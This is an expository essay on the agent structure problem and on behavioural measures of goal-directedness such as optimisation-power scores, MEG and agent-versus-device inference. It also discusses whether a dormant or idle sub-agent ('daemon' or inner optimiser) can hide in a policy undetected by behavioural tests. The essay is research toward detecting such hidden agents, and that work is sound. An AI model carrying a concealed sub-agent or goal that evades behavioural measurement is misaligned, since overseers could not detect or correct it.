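# Measuring agent structure in a policy from its behaviour, and detecting agents inside it

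## What behaviour and structure are, and why one might reveal the other

A policy is any system that receives observations and returns actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a trained neural network. Some policies may choose actions the way people usually imagine an agent does, by keeping a model of the world, predicting where each possible action would lead, and taking the one with the best result. Others follow a fixed rule or look up their actions in a long list of stored outputs. A policy that plans and one that uses a well-made list can behave in exactly the same way.

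In agent foundations, a field that studies what agents are and how to describe them mathematically, the agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that acts like an agent also works like one inside. *Agent structure problem*, a summary by the research group Dovetail, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet defined its terms precisely enough to prove or refute it. Dovetail's interest comes from AI safety. Developers usually train machine-learning systems to a measured level of performance, so if the conjecture holds in some usable form, that measurement gives a lower bound on how agent-like the system is. If the conjecture fails, some policies do reliably well across many environments without being agents. Dovetail counts that as good news too, since it regards such policies as less dangerous.

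### The loop, and two ways to describe a policy

A policy acts in a loop with its environment, which is whatever the policy interacts with. At each time step, the environment emits an observation *o* that depends on its current state. The policy's update function turns its memory *m* and the observation *o* into a new memory *m′*, and its output function turns *m′* into an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the loop repeats.

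The policy receives only observations, not the environment's full state, but its performance depends on that state. Performance means how well the policy does by a given time across a class of environments, the possible worlds in which someone tests it. The set-up requires no reward signal, but it assumes a clean border between policy and environment. This is a simplification, because any real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on.

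A policy's behaviour is the action it takes in response to each history of observations. This is a function, which *Behavior versus structure*, another of Dovetail's pages, defines in the textbook way as a set of ordered pairs of input and output. Two functions with the same pairs are therefore the same function, however the pairs were produced. A policy's structure is the program, circuit or internal states by which it computes its actions, which this definition leaves out. The expressions *x* + *x* and 2*x* have the same behaviour but different structures, as do quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different methods. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it, and properties such as length and running time belong to the algorithms rather than the function.

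Structure also differs from source code. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project on the problem, compares quicksort, which calls itself on smaller and smaller pieces of the list, with insertion sort written as two nested loops. The post then gives a second version of insertion sort that calls itself, as quicksort does, but argues that it is still insertion sort, which seems right. So the structure that matters here is less detailed than a program's text and more detailed than its behaviour, but it is hard to say exactly how detailed. The post suggests translating every sorting program into a formal language that contains exactly one quicksort and one insertion sort, but concedes that the translation might be uncomputable.

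In this usage, whether a policy is an agent is a question about its structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on neural networks that run optimizations of their own, similarly defines optimizers by the algorithm they implement, so a system is not an optimizer merely because its behaviour happens to maximize some objective. Structure matters in practice because it determines what a policy will do on inputs that an observer has not seen it handle.

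### A working hypothesis about agents

The working hypothesis is that agent structure consists of a world model, a planner and a representation of values. The world model starts without information about which world the policy is in and updates as observations arrive, very roughly as in Bayesian inference. The planner generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The policy then takes the action whose predicted outcome is best according to the representation of values.

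Alex Altair, who led the AI Safety Camp team in early 2024, described the ideal agent in *Talk transcript: What "structure" is and why it matters*. It has prior beliefs over all possible worlds, updates them perfectly, calculates what every possible action would lead to in each world, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Altair calls this totally impractical to build, but he expects many practical algorithms to approximate it, and the closer the approximation, the closer their performance to the ideal. The agent structure problem is whether the converse holds, so that near-optimal performance implies near-agent structure. Altair says, "Naively the answer is no".

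The three parts are a hypothesis, and Altair's team said it was very open to changing its mind. Dovetail's page *Agent* adds a boundary and input and output channels, and it allows the world model to be mixed up with the planning strategy. It also argues that a world model has to be there, because a sequence of actions that helps in one environment may do harm in another, so a policy that succeeds in both must be using its observations to determine which one it is in. It is hard to dispute that the policy's actions must depend on its observations in the right way, but concluding that there is a model inside takes a further premise. A table that stores an action for each history of observations also uses its observations, and nothing in it predicts anything.

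### Three programs with one behaviour

A small example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that a run lasts a fixed number of steps and that the programs involve no randomness.

- Program A is a planner. At each step it updates a world model, predicts the outcome of each action, and outputs the action that its values rank highest.
- Program B is a lookup table of A's outputs. Someone ran A in advance on every possible history of observations, wrote down each action, and threw A away. B finds the row for the current history and outputs the action in it.
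- Program C is the same table with a copy of A running beside it. At each step the copy updates its model, makes its predictions and picks an action. C deletes the pick and outputs the action from the table.

For every history *h*, A(*h*) = B(*h*) = C(*h*). A measure that depends on behaviour alone is a function of these pairs of history and action, so it must give all three programs the same score. Performance is such a measure, because the same actions in the same environment lead to the same states. Yet the programs have very different internal structures. A is an agent, and B contains nothing agent-like. C contains a sub-agent, which is a part of a policy that itself has agent structure. This sub-agent is idle, meaning that it never changes the policy's actions.

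The programs do differ in how long they take to produce an action and in size, since a table grows enormously with the length of the run. A comment under *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* describes a box with a red button and a wire that carries a current while someone presses the button. The box may be a plain switch, or it may send a radio signal to a nearby receiver connected to another circuit, which does some computations and signals back to close the contact. The commenter argues that an observer can conclude the box is a plain switch only by assuming that it works in the simplest way possible.

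The post's author mostly agreed, but replied that the delay between the press and the current is also evidence. The author still had a hunch that tests in many environments, combined with a program's size and running time, can narrow the possibilities enough to be useful. That may be right, but size and running time are facts about structure, so this approach uses more than input-output behaviour.

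### From Garrabrant's question to a hoped-for theorem

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that an astronomically large lookup table of conversations could pass the Turing test, and the philosopher Ned Block later used such a table to argue that intelligence depends on a system's internal mechanism. In agent foundations, the question of whether behaviour reveals structure dates from August 2019, when the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked on the forum LessWrong, "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?" His post is the oldest entry in *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page of LessWrong posts.

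Garrabrant thought the question badly specified. He was asking for definitions of its two fuzzy terms, agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture, that would make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he mostly expected that none existed. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the implication trivially true. A non-circular solution would need a class of programs that can be identified equally well by what they compute and by how they are written. Garrabrant saw a possible conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. He hoped that a probabilistic version might avoid this conflict.

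He did not accept the giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to get an agent-like table might be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to the observer's attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, good and bad, since something still has to pick out a good one.

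Program B satisfies this longer version because A computed B's rows. But the conjecture is now true of A, B and C alike, so knowing that it holds doesn't help anyone find out whether a given policy contains a planner.

The agent can also be far removed from the system whose behaviour we observe. A commenter asked whether the Sphex wasp, which responds the same way whenever it meets the same stimulus, might be part of an extended agent that searched among ancestral wasps. Garrabrant was inclined to let evolution count. But if "world model" covers anything that carries information about the world, and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes, then the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure is almost trivially true and doesn't explain how the wasp works.

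John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) treated the agent as something inside the system. Wentworth works on selection theorems, which describe what kind of system survives a filter, such as a demand for good performance. He hoped for a theorem that Thomas Kwa had formulated and offered a $5,000 bounty for. It would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states, then it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the model's size or the optimization power grows.

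Wentworth warned would-be solvers that "behavior equivalence gets no credit", and he gave no credit to the standard coherence theorems, which show only that certain choosers act as if they maximized a utility function. The words "very likely" matter here because B and C exist, at least on paper, so no theorem can show that good behaviour guarantees a working planner inside. A theorem might show that a realistic filter seldom lets through anything like B or C, and that possibility is the reason to think behaviour could be informative at all.

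Wentworth's notion of search requires a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range of possible goals and returns a plan. The process must also be nearly isolated from everything else, so that almost all the information crossing its border is the goal going in and the plan coming out. One commenter doubted that good policies need any such border, and described a program without one. It starts with some plan, then repeatedly samples a batch of world models, scores each model, and adjusts the plan a little for each one in proportion to its score. It should converge on the same plan as a program that first settles its beliefs and then acts on them, yet its memory never holds a model of what it believes overall. The commenter granted that this generally takes more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and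 planning apart. If that were shown, the separation could be inferred from good behaviour together with a limit on resources, though not from behaviour alone.

The same commenter suggested two counterexamples. A pathogen steers a whole population towards coughing without a plan. A computer with an automated exploit waits 24 hours and then takes over machines across the internet, though it has neither a world model nor a planner. Another reader replied that neither does this *robustly*, because immune systems adapt and people patch exploits. This is a fair reply, but it depends on what "robustly" means, since a policy is only ever robust over some range of environments.

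### Why the range of environments matters

Suppose a policy's performance is measured by whether it ever reaches the end of a maze. The rule "stay against the left wall" solves every maze without loops, because the walls are all connected and a walker who follows them eventually passes along every corridor. The rule needs no map, prediction or representation of the exit. There are infinitely many such mazes, so even perfect performance on an infinite class of environments can fail to be evidence of agent structure if the environments are too much alike. In his talk, Altair said that an algorithm that optimized in all mazes would impress people but not convince them that it was an agent.

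Good performance in more demanding environments does imply some internal structure, but in the two examples here that structure amounts to one remembered fact. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* proposes an environment in which the policy must repeat the last number it received, which is impossible without memory. In another, two buttons move a state up or down, and which button does which changes from run to run. A policy of reasonable size that always brings the state to the same value must remember what it has learned about the buttons. After that, it needs only a reflex, such as pressing the button that raises the state when the state is too low.

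Proofs have not come much closer to showing that a policy contains a planner. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a later result from Dovetail's research fellowship, shows that sufficiently robust policies of a simple kind must contain loops among their internal states. The post describes this feature as "a long way" from an agent.

### A reader's question about sub-agents

In April 2024 Altair published a loose formalism for the problem, which aims to derive a minimum amount of agent structure from a policy's performance. In a comment about sub-agents, a reader said that part of the goal seemed to be filtering out "daemons" or inner optimisers, and asked how one might tell the parts of a system apart and isolate the agentic one.

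Altair answered that he had not thought much about policies with several agents inside. He wrote that anything that measures the degree of agent structure "should register a policy with a sub-agent as having some ...". But the project uses performance to find a minimum, so it would miss an agent "hiding in there" that did not affect performance during the measured time interval, though it would detect the agent "in the limit". He added that nobody was yet discussing how to measure agent structure itself, and that whatever method people end up using could plausibly "be adapted to find multiple agents".

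These claims are remarks in a comment thread, without proofs, and need testing. To register the sub-agent in program C, a measure has to score C above B, which no measure of behaviour can do. A minimum that misses the sub-agent is still correct, but low. The "in the limit" claim is stronger, and whether it holds depends on what the hidden agent eventually does. A longer run may reveal a dormant sub-agent that changes the policy's actions only at times or on inputs that nobody has observed yet, but it can't reveal the planner in C, which always stays idle. To find several agents, the adaptation would have to include a way of counting them, because a single number for the degree of agent structure doesn't show how many agents produced it.

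## Scores that say how agent-like a policy's behaviour is

Researchers have nonetheless proposed several scores of goal-directedness, which measure how well the pursuit of some goal explains what a policy does. These are scores of behaviour, so none of them is struct(π), the degree of agent structure inside a policy. To compute one, an observer has to choose a goal or a class of goals and decide what a policy without goals would do. The behaviour doesn't supply either choice, and most of the problems with these scores come from having to make them.

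### How rare the success is

Suppose an observer can write a policy's presumed goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. The observer draws random policies, runs them in the same environments, and counts how many do at least as well as the policy under study:

score(π, *U*) = −log₂ P(a random policy gets at least as much expected utility as π)

If 1 random policy in 1,024 does as well, the score is 10 bits. If half of them do, it is 1 bit.

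The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he first applies it to outcomes. Given a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of how large each part of the outcome space is, the observer finds the share of the space that ranks at least as high as the actual outcome, then takes the logarithm of that share's reciprocal. Later in the post, Yudkowsky extends this to plans, asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. The formula above does the same for policies.

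A program with no model and no planner can get a very high score. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, even though a few lines of code solve the first task and no program that short writes songs. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really is harder for someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passed. People find it easy because they see the short program at once. His reply is a fair defence of the score as a measure of how small a target is.

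The score depends heavily on how the observer draws the random policies. If short programs are more likely than long ones, the program that prints ten million zeros is no longer rare, and its score drops sharply. Another commenter suggested such a distribution, which seems a better baseline for this purpose, though it makes the score depend on the programming language.

Easy goals cause a different problem, because the score can't exceed the rarity of complete success. A further comment imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power a search of the universe for any sign that the coin survived. It scores only about 1 bit, because half of all ordinary flips would also have met the goal.

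The score resembles a p-value, as one reader objected, because it gives the chance of doing *at least* this well without optimisation. It does not give the probability that an optimiser is present. If every optimiser that might be present would score 100 bits or more, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though only 1 random attempt in 1,024 would do as well.

All this assumes that the observer knows the goal. Otherwise, any outcome can be counted as a success by picking a goal to match it. Thirty coin flips produce some string, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits, because the string had a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of coming up. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the message needed to describe the system's behaviour, even after including the description of the goal.

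Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, builds this cost into her measure of goal-directed intelligence. It can be written as

g(π) = max over *U* of [score(π, *U*) − K(*U*)]

where K(*U*) is the description length of the utility function in bits. A utility function that rewards one random string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits to write down, so the gain disappears. A policy that wins at chess against many opponents keeps nearly all of its score, because the rules of chess and the instruction to win are short, while policies that win are extremely rare. The penalty deals with the made-up goal, but at a price. No program can compute K for every utility function, and K shifts by a constant when the observer changes the language, so a g of a few bits means little. Nobody can run the maximum over all utility functions either.

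### How well a goal predicts the actions

The rarity score uses only the total utility a policy obtains. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's individual actions instead. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is right to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and it measures how much attributing goals to a policy helps to predict its actions.

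Their method needs a policy, a model of how its actions affect the world, and a utility function *U*. It first lists every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, it takes the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and a level of competence. In a single decision this policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0 it picks at random, and when β is very large it nearly always takes the best action, so one can think of it as a noisy maximiser. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the best such predictor over a uniform guess:

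MEG(π, *U*) = max over noisy maximisers μ of E[Σ (log μ(action | observation) − log(1/number of actions))]

The sum runs over the decisions, and the expectation is over what π actually does.

Suppose a policy chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time in a single decision. The noisy maximiser that predicts it best also chooses that action 90% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47 bits, while a uniform guess averages −1 bit. The score is the difference, 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits, where H is the entropy of the choice. The paper's example is a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, it scores 0.19 nats (about 0.28 bits), and a mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats (1 bit).

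MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, replacing *U* with *aU* + *b* leaves it unchanged for any nonzero *a*. This matters because utility functions have no natural scale. An older method, which plugs the utility function directly into a formula with a fixed β, makes the mouse look more goal-directed towards 2*U* than towards *U*. Second, the score ranges from zero, for a uniformly random policy, to the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of actions available at each decision, for a uniquely optimal policy. Third, the score is zero whenever the policy's actions can't affect the utility.

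Because *a* can be negative, a policy that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. The paper defends this because neither result looks like an accident, but also offers a signed version for readers who disagree.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the maximum over a class of utility functions. The class may be a neural network with adjustable weights, or every utility function over some chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the variables include the policy's own actions and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. The choice of variables has to prevent this, as the complexity penalty does in Kosoy's measure. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would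 not be very insightful.

One test of the score used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The policy starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. The first policies tested acted at random for a fraction ε of their moves. With ε at 0.1, the score was 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function a small neural network could find. With ε at 0.9, both scores were below 0.1.

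The paper doesn't discuss the large gap at ε = 0.1 at length. A likely reason for the gap is that a noisy maximiser makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy is as likely to step towards the cliff by mistake as in any other direction. If so, the score depends on which mistakes a policy makes as well as how often it makes them.

Another experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal too. For the single square this score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. A true maximum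 over a class of utility functions that includes the true reward would be at least 37.8, but the search over neural-network weights can get stuck before reaching the maximum, so it guarantees only a lower bound.

The method has other limits. It requires the observer to run alternative policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough, and the computation may be intractable in large environments. If the policy pursues something that nobody thought to include among the variables, the score will be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which situations the policy encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the run in different regions and receive very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that methods that examine a system's internals could have advantages, but consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

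### Goal-seeker or fixed device

Both scores compare how well a goal is achieved with what would happen by chance. But a coin that always lands heads also beats chance, and it isn't useful to say that the coin wants to land heads. Yudkowsky therefore added the condition that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimisation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this condition into a calculation.

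Their input is a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. They compare two families of explanation. A device is a fixed rule that maps the history so far to probabilities over outputs, and an agent is a utility function together with a policy that mostly maximizes it. Each family assigns the recorded actions a probability, averaged over its members according to their prior weights. With even prior odds between the families, Bayes' rule gives

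P(agent | trajectory) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability that the family gives to the actions.

The tests used a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, so there were 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent's goal was one of the four balloons, and it occasionally took a wrong step. The experimenters moved a triangle around the grid by hand and scored its path. In this table, "cost" is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each family, so a lower value means a better fit.

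| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
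| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent family by about 940 to 1. The wall-following path is a useful check because a reader might see it as a purposeful attempt to avoid walls, but a short reactive rule explains it much better. The random path is classed as a device with 92% probability, but the calculation compares only the two families, and neither explains this path well.

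The result for the path that changes direction depends heavily on the observer's list of agents. If the list includes agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent cost is 30.3, which is lower than the device cost of 64.5, so the triangle is classed as an agent. Without them, the agent cost of the same path is 92.1, and the triangle is classed as a device.

A more ambitious version drops the hand-made lists and considers every computable device, giving a device of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. The difficulty, as Orseau and colleagues themselves point out, is that one of these devices is a general planner that takes a goal as data, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. They suggest also penalising devices for computation time, but the agent family's planning would carry no such penalty, and everything may start to look like an agent. To correct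 for this, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. It is hard to see how to choose the size of that correction except by picking one that gives the classifications one hoped for.

Even a perfect version of the score would not reveal the mechanism behind a policy's behaviour. The paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network is entirely reactive, yet it plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally looks ahead. An observer does better to treat it as an agent, because a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words. In this framework, calling a system an agent means that its goal gives a shorter explanation of its behaviour than its mechanism does.

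### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko's preprint *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) instead compares a system with a fixed ideal. The ideal comes from active inference, a theory that living things act to stay within a narrow range of expected states. This ideal is a weighted sum of three terms. Curiosity rewards situations that the agent's world model predicts badly. Empowerment measures how much information the agent's actions carry about future states, so it is high when the agent has many options and each has a predictable result. The third term represents inner optimisers with their own goals.

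To score a system, an observer needs a reward function *R* that the system's behaviour would maximize and another that corresponds to the ideal. STARC, a framework by Skalse and colleagues for comparing reward functions, puts each one into a standard form by removing differences that can't affect how policies rank and dividing out the scale. The score is the distance between the two standard forms. Zero means that the system's reward is equivalent to the ideal one, and larger numbers mean that the system is less agent-like.

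This distance is well defined once both rewards are given, but the system's reward is hard to infer from its behaviour. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, and more generally, many rewards that rank policies differently agree on which policy is best. The standard form doesn't remove this ambiguity, so the same policy can lie at many distances from the ideal, depending on which reward the observer picks.

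The preprint's claims about how agency arises are much less well supported. Kapelko argues that the ideal function is smooth. The argument works for curiosity once a small constant is added inside the logarithm. But empowerment contains a maximum over ways of choosing actions, and a maximum of smooth functions can have a kink, as the larger of *x* and −*x* does at zero. Kapelko cites a theorem about "maximal functions" to get around this, but the theorem uses that term for something else, a measure of how much a function varies near each point. Kapelko later says that the ideal function has been shown to be convex, but the preprint contains no derivation of this.

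Kapelko concludes from these properties that agency is highly likely to emerge spontaneously when developers train modern models. The preprint also calculates that functions close to the ideal make up a vanishing share of all functions, but the share would be the same for functions close to *any* chosen function, so this result isn't specific to agents. The case for emergence then relies on results about how large a network must be to approximate a smooth function and how fast optimisers solve sparse convex problems. These results can't be used to predict which function a network will learn when its developers train it on something else. The preprint reports no experiments, and its claim about emergence is a conjecture, though its distance may be worth developing.

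### Behaviour beside activations

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared behavioural scores with what they could read from inside the same system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids one step at a time towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares on a side and from fully open to maze-like, with ten random grids for each combination of size and openness and ten runs on each grid.

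The behavioural score was the share of moves that lay on a shortest path. It fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model completed the subgoal of fetching a key and reached the goal every time.

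Removing the door but leaving the key caused more trouble. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. By the measures above, this behaviour is slight evidence against the model pursuing the goal in the prompt and for it pursuing some other goal that involves keys.

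They then trained probes, small classifiers that recover information from a network's internal activations. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid with about 70% accuracy. It usually placed the model's own position and the goal within two squares of the truth, but it located walls poorly. Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. From activations taken just before the model acted, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. From activations taken before the model started to reason, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing.

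When the model made a bad move, the researchers checked whether the move would have been good on the map they had decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the bad moves would have been. They take this to mean that many failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. A purely behavioural score can't distinguish these causes, because it marks the move down in either case.

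The result is suggestive, but the same data give a reason for caution. The decoded map explained 82.5% of all moves on average, and the true grid explained more in nearly every condition. If the model were steering by the decoded map, we would expect the decoded map to explain more. The researchers reply that using only the most likely square for the model and for the goal discards uncertainty about their positions, and moves did fit better when they allowed several candidate positions. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

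Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's moves would change when they copied in activations from a run in which the model or the goal was elsewhere. Copying a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the moves. They changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. So the activations contain something like a map and a plan, but the experiments have not shown that the model uses the copy that the probes found. This distinction between containing information and using it will matter a great deal for sub-agents.

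### Whether any such score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that there is no further fact about the system for it to measure.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are weaker objections to MEG than others. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders. They acknowledge that MEG gives zero here, but correctly add that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. This means the environment gives no evidence either way, and MacDermott and colleagues already warn against reading a lack of evidence as a lack of goals. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way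 it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard say the result depends on whether the modeller counts the mouse's choice as affecting its utility. But if every choice leads to the same expected utility, the formula gives zero under both descriptions.

Their point about detail is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. When one goal is a list of conditions and another adds one more condition to that list, the behaviour observed often fits both. In CliffWorld, for example, the same policy was optimal for a goal of four squares and also fitted the narrower goal of reaching the nearest ones.

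Another objection is that the standard diagrams assume a single agent in an otherwise passive world. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, so the diagram has a loop that the usual calculation can't handle. Methods from game theory can handle it, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The critics add that looking inside a network doesn't automatically help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. The critics grant that a classifier's biases could explain the failure, but because both kinds failed, they infer that goals aren't directly encoded. Both kinds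 used only raw weights, however, so their failure is little evidence against methods that use other information. Arghal and colleagues, for example, recovered approximate goal positions from activations.

A defender of the scores can accept most of this and reply that a score can be relative without being arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, observers who choose the same environment, variables, class of utility functions and baseline will compute the same MEG for the same policy. The definition requires them to state those choices, and Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative in their paper's title. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the scores only in suitable settings.

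This reply seems right, but it means that "this policy is goal-directed" is true or false only relative to a specified class of goals. That may be good enough for comparing two policies under fixed conditions. It is less useful for discovering a goal that nobody thought of, because the score can't detect a goal outside the class.

### The three programs again

Fixing the frame doesn't help these scores distinguish programs by their structure. Program A plans, program B looks up A's actions in a table, and program C uses the table while an idle copy of A runs beside it. If a run consists of ten choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices reaches the goal, a random sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. A finds the right sequence, so its success has a rarity of 10 bits. Its MEG for reaching the goal is also 10 bits, one for each choice. B and C output the same ten actions,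 so they get the same scores.

Kosoy's penalty doesn't change this, because it applies to the utility function and not to the program that pursues it. The posterior of Orseau and colleagues is also equal for all three, because it depends only on the recorded observations and actions. Oddly, this means B is classified as an agent whenever A is, even though B is a fixed table from inputs to outputs, which is what the paper means by a device. The distance in Kapelko's preprint is also the same for all three, provided the observer derives the reward from behaviour in the same way each time.

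The methods of the grid study could tell the programs apart, because they also examine the programs' internals. A suitable probe would detect a plan in the working memory of A, and also in that of C, where the copy of A is still planning. B has no working plan. To tell A from C, the experimenter would have to alter the plan and check whether the program's next action changes, as it would in A but not in C.

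## From performance to a minimum amount of agent structure

Behavioural scores can't distinguish programs A, B and C, so a theorem about what is inside a policy needs a quantity that depends on the program itself. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) calls this quantity struct(π). Altair looks for a formula that gives the lowest possible value of struct(π) from a policy's performance, its size and how long it has run. Dovetail's summary, *Agent structure problem*, still refers readers to Altair's post for an accurate account of how the problem fits into the group's research.

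The formalism is a template and comes with no proof. Altair gives the type of each object, for instance that struct takes a policy and returns a number from 0 to 1, but leaves struct, the performance measure and the class of policies undefined. Trying to fill in the template is still useful because it reveals problems that are easy to miss in the informal question.

### From environments to a performance score

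For simplicity, observations and actions in this formalism are single bits. All environments in the class share one set of possible states, so that an observer can compare results across them. Each policy in the policy class must come with a description of how it works, because an input-output function alone has no structure to measure.

Running a policy π in each environment for *t* steps produces a collection of state sequences, and perf(π, *t*) turns that collection into one number. As a minimal requirement, Altair suggests that if every state one policy reaches is worse than every state another reaches, the first policy should get a lower number. This requirement is very weak because it doesn't rank policies whose results overlap.

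Expected utility is the most natural way to measure a policy's performance across a class of environments. It requires a utility function over states and a probability for each environment. If the class is finite, every environment can have the same probability, but a countably infinite class has no uniform distribution, so the observer has to choose weights.

How much performance tells us about structure depends heavily on the weights. Suppose each environment shows a sequence of bits, and the policy has to guess each bit before it appears. If all sequences are equally likely, every policy gets half its guesses right on average, whether it plans or always guesses 0, so performance carries no information about structure. People often use results of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems, to argue that a successful algorithm needs knowledge specific to its domain. Lattimore and Hutter (2011),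 in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue instead for a universal bias that lets an algorithm succeed on all problems with some compressible pattern.

Altair also leans towards weighting environments by something like their description length. He thinks an agent should be able to reasonably anticipate the weights, and that uncomputable weights would be somewhat unfair. This objection applies to the purest version of the idea, which weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that produces it, because no program can compute that length in general.

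Measuring performance by expected utility doesn't guarantee that the best policies work by maximizing utility. A policy may reach good states by a quite different method, or pursue a slightly different utility function. Altair suspects that an ordering of states from worse to better might be enough, without any utilities, but he isn't sure when such an ordering can rank whole collections of results. If one policy reaches the best state in one environment and the worst in another, while a second policy reaches a middling state in both, the ordering doesn't determine which did better.

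### The filter

Altair next discards the policies that perform badly, keeping only those with perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r*. A lookup table of a good policy's outputs passes this test, so he also limits the policy's description length to *n* bits. A table soon exceeds this limit as runs get longer. A shorter policy with the same behaviour must compress the table, and whatever structure does the compressing is part of the policy.

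The limit *n* can't be too low. If no program of *n* bits performs well, no policy passes the filter, and any claim about "every surviving policy" is vacuously true. Altair therefore requires *n* to be at least the length of a policy that is an agent. He presumes that, under a suitable definition of agent structure, the most agent-like policy will perform ideally, at least in the long run, and so pass the filter.

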